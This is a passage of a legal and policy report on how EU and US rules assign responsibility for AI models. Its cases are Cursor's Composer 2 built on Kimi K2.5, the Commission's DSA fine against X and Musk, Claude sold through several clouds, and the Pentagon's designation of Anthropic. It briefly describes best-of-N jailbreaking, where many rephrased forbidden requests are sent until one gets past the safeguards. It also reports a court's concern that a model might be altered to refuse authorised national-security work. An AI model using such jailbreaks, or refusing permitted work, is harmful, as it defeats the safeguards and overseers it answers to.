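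VentureBeat reported that a developer known as Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a local server and reading the requests. One contained the model's internal identifier, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor soon confirmed the connection, and Aman Sanger, one of its founders, admitted that leaving it out had been a mistake. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then named the base model. The team had trained Kimi K2.5 further, first on a large dataset of mostly code and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and the training favours the attempts that work.

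Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor therefore supplied the other three quarters, which is about three times the original training compute and nine times the one-third limit. For Composer 2.5, which has the same base, Cursor's *Composer* page put the company's own share at 85%, or 5.7 times the original compute and 17 times the limit.

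A modifier passes the limit once its own share exceeds a quarter of the total compute, so Robinson's estimate could be far off without changing the result. It is not certain which compute counts, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of it to generate attempts, and for models without systemic risk the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to changes in the parameters. But about 89% of Cursor's compute would have to be excluded to bring it down to the limit. Robinson gave the figure to show that Composer 2 was much more than Kimi under another name, but it is also the best public evidence that Cursor's maker is a provider.

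Anysphere could also argue that a model specialised in programming isn't general-purpose. This seems weak, because the guidelines count code as text and Composer 2 also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web. Or it could argue that somebody else controlled the weights. Moonshot said, in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a platform hosted by Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. But Cursor designed the training, and the identifier that Fynn found began with "accounts/anysphere", which suggests that the modified model sat in Anysphere's own account. Fireworks looks like a host, and Moonshot had no evident control over the changes.

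Composer 2 may also pose systemic risk in the legal sense even if Kimi K2.5 doesn't. Digital Applied (2026) reported that the earlier Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, and compute depends on the number used. If Kimi K2 also used 32 billion, the formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24 operations. This leaves out Moonshot's further work on K2.5, so the true total for the base model is higher and could be above or below the 10^25 threshold.

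The guidelines count the compute used to train any weights that a company starts from. If Kimi's 3 × 10^24 operations are a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took at least 1.2 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. On the same assumptions, Composer 2.5 took at least 2 × 10^25. These figures are rough, but a regulator would have good reason to ask for exact ones. On these estimates, being unable to find out Kimi's compute would not have exempted Cursor, because its own contribution to Composer 2, about 9 × 10^24, exceeds both replacement limits.

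If Cursor offered Composer 2 in the EU, its maker, Anysphere, was very probably the model's provider, and Moonshot remained the provider of Kimi K2.5. Anysphere would have to publish a summary of the training data it added. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, listed that data as undisclosed for Composer 2.5.

SpaceX has since bought Anysphere for $60 billion (Channel Insider, *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*), and Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Renaming an old model doesn't place it on the market again, so Anysphere should remain the provider of the Composer models it released earlier. It is less clear who will be the provider of the next model. Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, are training it from scratch with ten times the total compute,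 so the one-third rule won't apply. The provider will depend on which company is having the model developed and whose trademark it carries.

### The representative in the EU

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before releasing a model. Article 54 requires a written mandate, and the AI Office can demand a copy (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). Alder Inc. could probably appoint Alder Ireland.

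The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties. The representative must also keep the documentation available for ten years after the release, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, and give the AI Office information on request. This gives the authorities a contact in Europe who must answer them. They can write to the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it, as Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) explained.

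The representative's tasks don't include paying the provider's fines, and a small office with a set of documents can't switch off a model in California. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. This warns the AI Office, but also leaves it without a European contact for the provider when it most needs one.

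A provider that appoints no authorised representative is in breach. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine it or require it to withdraw the model from the market. The guidelines don't transfer the duty to a host or reseller. If the provider has no money or staff in Europe, the Commission's main leverage is the provider's wish to keep selling there. That leverage is weaker for a model with downloadable weights, because copies stay in use after the provider withdraws it.

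Many providers of such models don't need a representative, because the Act exempts those that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a common open-source licence. The modified version permits commercial use and requires attribution, which the guidelines accept as a condition. Moonshot may therefore need an EU representative only if Kimi K2.5 took more than 10^25 operations to train. Anysphere couldn't use this exemption for Composer 2.5, because it offers the model only through its own product.

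### The code of practice and the names on it

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. If a provider has signed the code, the AI Office mainly checks whether it follows the code, and the Commission may take this into account when it sets a fine. A provider that hasn't signed has to prove compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information.

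Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice. By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The page gives no reason for the shorter list. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, but a merger or a correction could also remove a name. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Neither Moonshot nor Anysphere was on the list.

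Most entries on the public list of signatories are trade names. "Google" could mean the American company that develops the models, its Irish subsidiary or their parent, Alphabet. The signed forms may be more precise, but the public list doesn't show which legal entity signed. This is now a practical problem for Anysphere. Its new owner, SpaceX, also develops Grok, and the list doesn't show whether the "xAI" signature covers Anysphere's models.

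## X, xAI and Elon Musk: a group and its owner treated as one provider

The Digital Services Act (DSA) also places its duties on a "provider", but unlike the AI Act it doesn't define the word. The Commission interpreted the word broadly on 5 December 2025, when it fined the provider of X (formerly Twitter) €120 million and decided that this provider consisted of three companies and Elon Musk.

The case was about a platform, not an AI model. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), X had broken the DSA in three ways. Anyone could buy its blue "verified" badge, which misled users about whose identity X had checked. Its advertisement archive was unreliable and hard to search, and X obstructed researchers who were entitled to see public data. But one of the fined companies, X.AI Holdings, also owned the AI developer xAI, and nothing in the Commission's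 argument about groups and owners is specific to social networks.

*What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the fine as the first on a very large online platform under the DSA. The Commission had not published the decision when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it in late January 2026. The released copy lacks some confidential details, such as the size of Musk's stake.

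### The chain above the Dublin company

In April 2023 the Commission designated X as a very large online platform, which gives it extra duties. It addressed the designation to a subsidiary in Dublin, now called X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), and sent copies to two American parent companies. By December 2025 the group had this structure, from the top down:

| Company or person | Place in the group | Fined? |
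| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | Controls X.AI Holdings | Yes |
| X.AI Holdings Corp. | Has owned all of X Holdings since 28 March 2025; also owns all of X.AI Corp. | Yes |
| X.AI Corp. | The AI developer, a sister company of X's companies | No |
| X Holdings Corp. | Owns all of X Corp. | Yes |
| X Corp. | Owns all of XIUC through two companies whose names are confidential | No |
| XIUC | The Dublin company, X's main establishment in the EU | Yes |

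In July 2024 the Commission had first treated a larger group as the provider: Musk and every company he controlled. This "Musk Group" included the rocket company SpaceX, the tunnelling company The Boring Company, the neurotechnology company Neuralink, and xAI. The names came from XIUC, which had told the Commission that it "believed" Musk controlled them. Tesla, which Musk also runs, was not among them. By the final decision the Commission had dropped every company that was not above XIUC in the chain.

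### How the subsidiary's duty became the owner's

When a law leaves a word undefined, EU courts look at the word's ordinary meaning, its context, and the law's aims and drafting history. The Commission argued that in ordinary speech a provider is any person, company or economic entity that provides a service. As for context, the DSA regulates an activity, whatever the legal form of the business that carries it out.

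The argument from the law's aims was more practical. Many of the DSA's rules concern how a platform's pages look and work, and a local subsidiary often can't change those because its parent makes the decisions. In those cases, a duty placed only on the subsidiary would bind a company that couldn't comply.

The Commission also relied on the DSA's rules for fines. A fine can be up to 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, and the DSA defines turnover by reference to the EU's merger regulation, which counts the revenue of an "undertaking". In EU competition law, an undertaking can include several legal entities. The Commission concluded that a provider under the DSA can likewise be a single economic unit. EU law treats several legal entities, or entities and their owner, as one such unit when one of them decides for the rest.

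The rules for fines support this conclusion less than the Commission suggested. They show that lawmakers wanted a group's revenue to count when a regulator works out the maximum fine, but not that every member of the group owes the fine. The American state laws, for instance, count the group's revenue without requiring every member to pay.

The Commission used competition case law to decide who belonged to X's unit. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a parent with 100% of a subsidiary's shares can exercise decisive influence over it, and that a regulator may presume the parent does so. The parent can rebut the presumption by proving that the subsidiary decided its own conduct. Every shareholding in the chain from XIUC up to X.AI Holdings was 100%, so the Commission could presume decisive influence at every level without showing which company had made which decision.

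In May 2025, X wrote to the Commission that XIUC would exercise exclusive decision-making authority over X in the EU. This might have served as a rebuttal, because XIUC's parents would have a good case if XIUC really exercised that authority. But it was a promise about future conduct from a company under investigation, and the infringements had already been going on for twenty months.

The main case X cited in reply was *Sumal* (2021). The Court of Justice held there that a victim of a parent's infringement could claim damages from a subsidiary if the companies formed one economic unit and the subsidiary's own business had a specific link with the infringement. X argued that the Commission likewise had to show a link between each member of the Musk Group and the conduct on X. The Commission answered that *Sumal* concerned liability passing down from a parent to its subsidiary. Here liability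 was passing up, and the Commission said the courts had never required such a link in that direction.

The distinction is sensible because a parent can usually stop its subsidiary from breaking the law, whereas a subsidiary can rarely stop its parent. But it wouldn't have justified the original Musk Group, because in 2024 SpaceX was neither above nor below XIUC. Liability would have had to pass up from XIUC to Musk and then down to SpaceX, and the condition in *Sumal* should apply on the way down. The final decision avoids the problem, since all the other addressees are above XIUC.

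### The evidence about Musk

The presumption based on full ownership didn't apply to Musk, because X Holdings also had minority shareholders. The Commission therefore needed evidence that he actually controlled the companies, and much of it came from X. In 2024 XIUC had stated that Musk "ultimately controls X Holdings Corp." The Commission also cited the company's articles of association, a 2022 filing with the US securities regulator and a 2024 order from a federal court in California. The order described Musk as chairman, sole director and controlling shareholder of the company that took over Twitter.

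The rest of the evidence was Musk's own posts. In November 2022 he announced that the blue badge would cost $8 a month, and later that month that it would return alongside grey badges for governments and gold ones for companies. In February 2023 he defended ending free access to the interface that outside software, including researchers' software, uses to read X's data.

These posts are better evidence than a list of shareholders because they concern the decisions behind two of the three infringements. Nothing the Commission lists connects Musk with the advertising archive, though he shares liability for that fine too. The posts about badges and data access also predate 28 August 2023, when the DSA's duties began to apply to X. On the Commission's theory, neither limitation matters, since whoever has decisive influence over the business answers for all its infringements. If the Commission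 had needed to prove Musk's part in each decision, the advertising case against him would have been much weaker.

Musk held most of the shares and announced product changes in public. Few regulators will have such convenient evidence of control. At Anthropic, a trust and the founders' company split the power to choose directors, so a regulator would find it much harder to show that either one decides how the business behaves.

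### The fine and the missing revenue

The Commission set the fine at €45 million for the badges, €35 million for the advertising archive and €40 million for researchers' access to data. It published no formula for these amounts. It weighed how serious the infringements were, noting that they had lasted at least 27 months, and how many people used X. It also considered the group's size, so that the fine would deter it, and treated the law's newness as a reason for leniency.

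All four addressees are jointly and severally liable, so the Commission can demand the full €120 million from any one of them. If a subsidiary has no money, the Commission can pursue the others, but it would still need to find assets it could reach, and three of the four have addresses in the United States.

To check that each fine was below the 6% maximum, the Commission wanted the revenue of the whole unit that Musk controlled. X supplied only the 2024 figure for X Holdings and none for X.AI Holdings, so any revenue that xAI earned was missing. SpaceX's revenue was also missing and may have belonged in the total. The merger regulation counts the revenue of those who control a business and of the other companies they control, which includes SpaceX if Musk counts as a controller for this purpose. A company's revenue can therefore raise the maximum fine even if the company is not part of the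 provider.

The missing revenue figures made no difference this time. The Commission noted that even the three fines together did not exceed 6% of X Holdings' turnover, which is confidential but must have been at least €2 billion, since the fines totalled €120 million. A fine close to the maximum would be harder to defend without full revenue figures, and the Commission would have to estimate the missing revenue or force the group to disclose it.

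The Commission also charges large platforms an annual supervision fee, and it had calculated X's fee from the consolidated accounts of X Corp. X argued that the fee was based on the Dublin company and that the fine should be too. The Commission corrected X about the fee, adding that X Corp. was simply the level at which the group drew up joint accounts and that a fee is not a punishment. So under one law, the Commission addressed its designation of the platform to XIUC, used X Corp.'s accounts to set the fee and included Musk in the fine. Each choice has a reason, but a company that knew only the first two would hardly have predicted the third.

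Fabbri concluded that enforcing the DSA had become a matter of corporate governance as well as platform governance. Fabbri also thought that large platforms worry more about having to reveal how they work than about fines of this size. For Musk, being named personally may matter more than the amount of the fine.

### X.AI Holdings' challenge

X.AI Holdings asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision (EUR-Lex, *Action brought on 16 February 2026*, 2026). Failing that, the company wants the court to remove it from the decision or cancel its fines. In three of its eight pleas, it disputes what the DSA requires on badges, advertisements and data. The other five mostly concern whether and how the Commission could hold it responsible.

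One plea is that the Commission never designated X.AI Holdings. Under the EU treaties a decision binds only those to whom it is addressed, and the 2023 designation was addressed to the Dublin company. The Commission had already answered this argument in the decision. Under the DSA it designates a service, whereas under the Digital Markets Act, a related competition law, it designates a company. It also could not ask who owned the platform before the designation, because it could request only the number of users. This answer seems right, because if every parent needed its own designation, a platform's owner could escape responsibility for a while by inserting a new holding company.

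The two sides are more evenly matched on the plea about the word "provider". X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission's reading goes against the DSA's text, context, history and purpose. Its textual argument is helped by a comparison with the Digital Markets Act, where lawmakers wrote "undertaking" instead of "provider", though they negotiated the two laws at about the same time. The Commission conceded that EU laws use "provider" inconsistently, sometimes for one legal person and sometimes for a whole economic unit. The legislative history doesn't settle much either. The Commission's original proposal put many duties on the "online platform", and during the negotiations most of these became duties of "providers", which could mean the operating company or the group behind it.

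The purpose favours the Commission, and EU judges give purpose a lot of weight. XIUC could hardly have redesigned the badge against Musk's wishes. But the court could accept that and still require proof that each parent took part in the decisions at issue. That would leave a strong case against Musk over the badges and a much weaker one against a holding company that had only held shares.

X.AI Holdings also disputes the use of the single economic unit doctrine. It argues that the doctrine is an exception to the rule that people answer only for their own conduct, and that regulators can't extend it to the DSA without a mandate from lawmakers. It adds that the Commission failed to prove that the four formed a unit, and that in any case nobody had misused the corporate form. Requiring misuse would bring EU law close to American veil piercing. The misuse argument looks weak, because the presumption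 in *Akzo Nobel* depends on ownership and doesn't require abuse. The mandate argument is stronger, because the best evidence of a mandate is the definition of turnover, which directly concerns only the size of a fine.

The applicant's strongest arguments probably concern the dates. The infringements began on 28 August 2023 and X.AI Holdings acquired X on 28 March 2025, so it owned X for a little over eight of the 27 months. The Commission still made it liable for the full amount. X.AI Holdings says that part of the period came before its incorporation, and a company that doesn't yet exist can't influence a subsidiary. The Commission could reply that the economic unit had existed under Musk all along and merely gained another holding company. But the Commission had explained that it must address decisions to legal entities because it can't address them to economic units.

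A related plea is that X.AI Holdings never had a proper chance to defend itself. In July 2024 the Commission sent its preliminary findings, which set out the accusations, to XIUC, X Holdings and Musk, but not to X.AI Holdings, which did not yet own X. The Commission asked about the new ownership in June 2025, but that did not amount to an accusation against X.AI Holdings. If the Commission borrows the liability rules of competition law, the court may well expect it to give each company it fines a formal chance to reply.

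If either of these points succeeds, the court could annul the decision for X.AI Holdings alone, and the other three addressees would remain liable for the whole €120 million. The court often takes two years or more over a case of this size, so a judgment may not come before 2028. The decision requires any addressee that challenges it to pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee in the meantime.

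### The Irish investigation

Courts in Ireland have already considered part of the same question. The country's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, enforces the DSA alongside the Commission. In late 2025 it began investigating whether users could properly appeal when X refused to remove a post they had reported. Irish Legal News' *High Court* describes the notice that opened the case. The regulator addressed it to the "provider of X in the European Union" and sent it to XIUC, X Holdings and Musk, but not to X.AI Holdings, which the Commission fined a few weeks later as part of the same provider.

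Musk and X Holdings went to the High Court in December 2025. According to Echo Live's *Elon Musk and X granted High Court permission to challenge*, they argued that they were based in the United States, had no contracts with European users for the service, and did not provide it, whereas XIUC did. They also argued that the regulator had no power to begin an investigation before deciding whether they were providers. XIUC brought a separate challenge, mainly about the scope and clarity of the investigation. The judge let both cases proceed and suspended the investigation.

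By the time of a hearing in June 2026, the regulator had taken the same view as the Commission. *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has 'decisive influence' over X* (Irish Times, 2026) reported this and added that a finding against X could lead to fines of up to 6% of turnover.

In November 2026 Mr Justice Barry O'Donnell rejected the challenge by Musk and X Holdings and lifted the suspension. According to Irish Legal News, the judge pointed out that they could raise the same issues again if the investigation went against them. The ruling therefore lets the regulator investigate them but does not establish that either is a provider. The judge also meant it as a "form of lead judgment", as quoted in The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026), so that the court could decide the related cases more briefly.

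The second ruling came within three weeks. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk fails in second challenge against Irish media watchdog investigation protocols* (2026) reported that the court had refused an application by an arm of X, which appears to be XIUC's challenge. Musk was a notice party (someone affected by a case who did not bring it). The ruling went further than the first on the meaning of "provider". O'Loughlin (2026), in *Elon Musk fails in second challenge against Irish media watchdog*, reported that lawyers had successfully argued that the term could cover more than one legal entity and that the other side could not "atomise" it.

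This helps the Commission, but only partly. An Irish court can't bind the General Court on the meaning of EU law, and a word that can cover several entities doesn't necessarily cover a particular parent or shareholder. The Commission still has to show that Musk and X Holdings are part of the provider.

The regulator's notice shows a practical way to begin when ownership is unclear. The regulator named a role, the provider of X, and sent the notice to everyone who might fill it, so no company could delay the investigation by pointing to another. But people may be under investigation for a year or more without knowing whether the law applies to them.

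### Applying the reasoning to Grok

None of these cases covered Grok, xAI's chatbot. A regulator with a complaint about Grok would first have to decide which activity caused the problem, because that determines which law applies and which provider the regulator must identify. The DSA, which covers how X spreads Grok's output, applies to the provider of X, while the AI Act covers the model and applies to the provider of Grok.

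On the Commission's reasoning, X.AI Holdings and Musk could answer for the platform because they are above it in the ownership chain. X.AI Corp. is only a sister company, so liability would have to pass down to it, and the condition in *Sumal* should apply again. The specific link that condition requires would be fairly easy to find here. When Musk announced in March 2025 that xAI had bought X, he wrote that the two would combine their data, models, computing power, distribution and staff. Five weeks later, X told the Commission that X Corp. would continue to operate independently of X.AI Corp. A regulator would have good reason to ask which statement was accurate.

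The Commission can't simply apply the same argument to the AI Act, because the argument started from the DSA's lack of a definition of "provider". The AI Act defines the term, and its definition starts with natural and legal persons, which suggests one named company. Suppose Alder Ireland became the official provider of the Alder group's next model. If the AI Office could treat Alder Ireland and its owner as a single economic unit, the owner's full shareholding would create a presumption of decisive influence, and the maximum fine would be based on $4 billion of revenue. Otherwise the AI Office would have to prove that Alder Inc. had the model developed, or perhaps accept a maximum of €15 million.

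xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which changes SpaceX's position under the DSA. In 2024 X could argue that SpaceX worked in an unrelated market and merely had the same controlling owner. If SpaceX now owns all of X.AI Holdings, it is above XIUC in the chain, and the presumption in *Akzo Nobel* applies to it directly. The Commission could name SpaceX as part of the provider of X and count its revenue towards the maximum fine without relying on Musk's shareholding. For infringements before the merger, though, SpaceX could make the same objection about dates that X.AI Holdings is making now.

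## One model sold through several clouds: who runs it and who answers for it

Unlike the companies fined over X, which all had the same owner, the companies that provide Anthropic's Claude models to customers are mostly separately owned, so contracts set each company's role. Because these contracts differ, two businesses using the same Claude model can have different companies running it, checking for misuse and deciding whether to end their access.

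### Six routes to the same model

A business can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft. AWS and Google each offer it in two forms. In one, Anthropic runs the model and the cloud company handles access and billing. In the other, the cloud company runs the model. AWS calls the version it runs Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, which has two hosting options, and Anthropic operates both.

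| Route | Who runs the model? | Who holds a working copy of the weights? | Does Anthropic receive the prompts? | Who watches for misuse? | Who contracts with the customer? | Who can cut the customer off? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic | Anthropic and AWS | Either |
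| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | No | AWS | Anthropic for the model, AWS for the service | AWS; Anthropic has a contractual right |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Anthropic, on Google's machines | Yes | Anthropic | Anthropic and Google | Either |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Not normally | Google | Anthropic for the model, Google for the service | Google; Anthropic has a contractual right |
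| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines or its own | Yes | Anthropic | Anthropic as seller, Microsoft for the account | Either |

Some of these entries are inferences. The companies say little about where the weights are, but whoever runs a model needs a working copy of them. A cloud company that controls a customer's account can presumably close it, even if Anthropic runs the model.

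According to the Bedrock documentation, AWS has a separate account for each model developer in each cloud region. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into these accounts, which AWS staff operate and the developer can't enter. Anthropic may own Claude, but it can't access the copies that serve Bedrock customers.

AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* describes the Claude models as "sold by Anthropic" but the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed, as sold by AWS. The seller is therefore the developer in one case and the host in the other, although AWS offers both on the same service.

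A Bedrock customer in the EU, Switzerland or Britain accepts terms from Anthropic Ireland, Limited, and a customer elsewhere accepts them from Anthropic, PBC, the American parent. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* divide direct customers the same way.

The contracts give customers limited recourse. In its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the cloud platforms on which it sells Claude. Its commercial terms limit most damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a business that spent $20,000 on Claude in that time and lost $2 million could usually recover no more than $20,000 from Anthropic. An injured third party hasn't agreed to that limit, but would have to work out which company to sue.

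Anthropic and the cloud providers also split the power to switch off access. Anthropic's terms let it suspend a Bedrock customer that breaks its usage policy, but since it can't enter the accounts, it would probably have to ask AWS to carry out the suspension. Google sets the retirement dates for the models it manages, and Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* warns that these can differ from Anthropic's own. An old Claude model could therefore stay available on Google Cloud after Anthropic withdraws it elsewhere.

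Even customers who buy directly from Anthropic depend on other companies. Anthropic reserves the right to suspend its service if a vendor cuts off something Anthropic needs to provide Claude. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic uses infrastructure from three large cloud companies for all its products.

### Who reviews the prompts

For most Claude models on Bedrock, prompts have never left AWS. Claude Fable 5 became an exception in June 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use the model only if they let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic. Anthropic would keep them for 30 days, and its staff could review them.

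Anthropic wanted the data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Each version may look like an ordinary failed attempt. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be even harder to recognise from a single prompt.

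According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS no longer shares prompts and answers from Fable models with Anthropic. AWS itself now keeps them for up to 30 days and carries out the human review that Anthropic requires. The old setting, "provider_data_share", still unlocks the models but no longer shares data, so a customer that relied on its name would wrongly think Anthropic was receiving its prompts.

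Anthropic's service terms, as of a July 2026 copy, still allow it to retain and review prompts sent to these models through a cloud platform. The terms describe what Anthropic may do and AWS describes what happens now, so both can be accurate. But a regulator that read only the terms would send its questions about a Bedrock customer to Anthropic, which doesn't have the answers.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models that require this extra monitoring, including all the Fable models, and says that the policies "follow the model" onto every cloud. The 30-day rule does apply on every cloud, but who does the review depends on how the customer accesses the model.

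Some customers will soon do part of the monitoring themselves. Under the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme, eligible organisations can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported that alerts will go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic will read them. Anthropic's real-time filters still apply. This arrangement suits a bank that can't let outsiders read its data, but it works poorly if the employee who handles the alerts is the one misusing Claude.

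### Where a request runs

Cloud companies often send a request to whichever data centre has spare capacity. This practice, called cross-region routing, can move a request to another country without the customer doing anything. Customers limit it by choosing which endpoint, or address, their software sends requests to.

The Google-managed route offers three kinds of endpoint. A global endpoint can use any region with capacity, a multi-region endpoint stays within either the United States or the EU, and a regional endpoint uses one named region. Multi-region and regional endpoints cost 10% more than global ones. Regional endpoints serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, so a French company that wants a newer model can keep its requests inside the EU but can't restrict them to France.

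Foundry offers less choice. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can let requests run anywhere or, with Azure hosting, keep them in the United States. Microsoft's documentation confirms that there is no European equivalent. InfoQ (2026) quoted a Reddit user who said that a client, a big Dutch bank, had banned using Claude through Foundry because of how it handles data, but an anonymous post is weak evidence about any particular bank.

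AWS asks customers of the Claude Platform on AWS to accept that Anthropic will process their data outside AWS "in a location of Anthropic's choosing", so they can't reliably tell from the service's name who owns the machines. According to AWS's introduction to the service, customers can still limit where their data is processed by adding an instruction to each request.

From the choice of endpoint, a customer, or a regulator that asks the customer, can learn only where a request could have run. A global endpoint hardly narrows that down. To find out where the request actually ran, they would have to ask the company that routed it.

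When Bedrock sends a Fable request to another Region, AWS stores the prompt and answer in the Region that processed them. The location of that copy shows where the model ran, but AWS normally deletes it within 30 days. AWS keeps no such copy for most other Claude models on Bedrock. Foundry attaches identifiers to each reply so that support staff can find the request in both Anthropic's and Microsoft's systems. An investigator could also use them to match the two companies' records.

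This makes location a weaker test of which company is responsible. The cloud company in the Alder example ran the model in Germany, so German authorities had an obvious place to start. With a global endpoint, one conversation could involve data centres in several countries. The location of the data can determine which authorities may demand the data, but not which company could have prevented the harm.

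### One incident, followed down each route

Suppose criminals take over a small company's account and use Claude Fable 5.2 to attack hospital computers, and patients die. Suppose also that the harm is serious enough that the developer must report it under the American state laws and the EU AI Act.

On every route, that duty falls on Anthropic, as the frontier developer and normally the EU provider, not on the company that hosts Claude. But the route affects whether Anthropic knows there is anything to report.

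If the customer bought Claude directly from Anthropic, Anthropic's automated systems would probably detect the attack first. The customer might also notice an unexpected bill, and its contract requires it to tell Anthropic promptly if it thinks somebody has taken over its account. That requirement wouldn't apply if an employee carried out the attack from a properly secured account, although Anthropic could still ask the customer for information.

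Foundry works in much the same way. Anthropic runs the safety checks and reviews what they flag. When the model is hosted on Azure, Anthropic stores the flagged prompts on Microsoft's infrastructure but keeps the scores from its safety checks on its own systems. But Microsoft handles identity and billing, so Anthropic may need its help to identify the customer. The two services that Anthropic manages on AWS and Google Cloud should be similar, because there too the company that sees the misuse has the duty to report it.

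On Bedrock, AWS would probably notice the attack first. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks on all traffic to Fable models and possible review by AWS staff of anything flagged. AWS can then email the customer for an explanation and suspend the account if it gets no reply. Anthropic would not learn of the attack through any of these steps.

AWS's published terms, in a copy reproduced by ConductAtlas, state that AWS "may share" information about a customer's use of a model with the model's developer, but don't require it to. The information can't include the customer's content. The April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also mentioned sharing anonymised figures from its safety checks. These might show that suspicious requests had doubled in a month without identifying a customer who had attacked a hospital.

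The Google-managed route has the same weakness. Google Cloud uses its own monitoring to check that customers follow Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic says the retained data stays with Google. On both routes, whether Anthropic hears about the attack in time depends on its agreement with the host. That agreement may well require a warning, since Anthropic has good reason to want one, but customers and the public can't rely on that.

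Illinois, for example, gives a developer only 72 hours to report an incident. If that period starts when the developer learns of the incident, Anthropic could report a Bedrock incident weeks after it happened and still comply. If it starts when the incident happens, Anthropic could miss the deadline before it learned of the incident.

The problem gets worse if the criminals use several routes. If they sent a third of their requests through Bedrock, a third through Google and a third directly to Anthropic, each company would see a smaller and less suspicious pattern. Anthropic justified its 30-day rule by saying it needed to compare many requests, but under the present arrangements nobody can compare the requests from all three routes.

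Hosts already report one kind of content, apparent child sexual abuse material, to outside bodies. If AWS detects such material on Bedrock, it may report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house, or to another authority without waiting for the model's developer.

### The Pentagon's ban and models inside other products

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department raised the question of what customers know about the models they use. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, after the talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label more often goes to companies suspected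 of links with hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

The restrictions cover the department's own use of Claude and its contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). To comply, a contractor has to find out where it uses Claude. A list of its payments to Anthropic won't be enough, because charges for Claude may be on its AWS, Google or Microsoft bill. Those charges are fairly easy to find, because the contractor's own staff had to enable the model and Claude has its own unit of charge on Microsoft's bill.

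Products built on Claude are harder to identify. A contractor's programming tool, document search or customer-service software may send requests to Claude without showing its name, and some products switch between several models. Cursor, for example, launched Composer 2 without saying that it was built on Kimi K2.5. The contractor has to ask each supplier, which may have to ask its own suppliers. The contractor must also separate its Pentagon work from the rest, which is difficult if all its programmers use the same tool.

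Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal bases. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled against one of the designations. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security from Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

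On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing national-security work that the department considered authorised under the contract (Huamani, 2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The California victory had therefore not freed contractors from the ban. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

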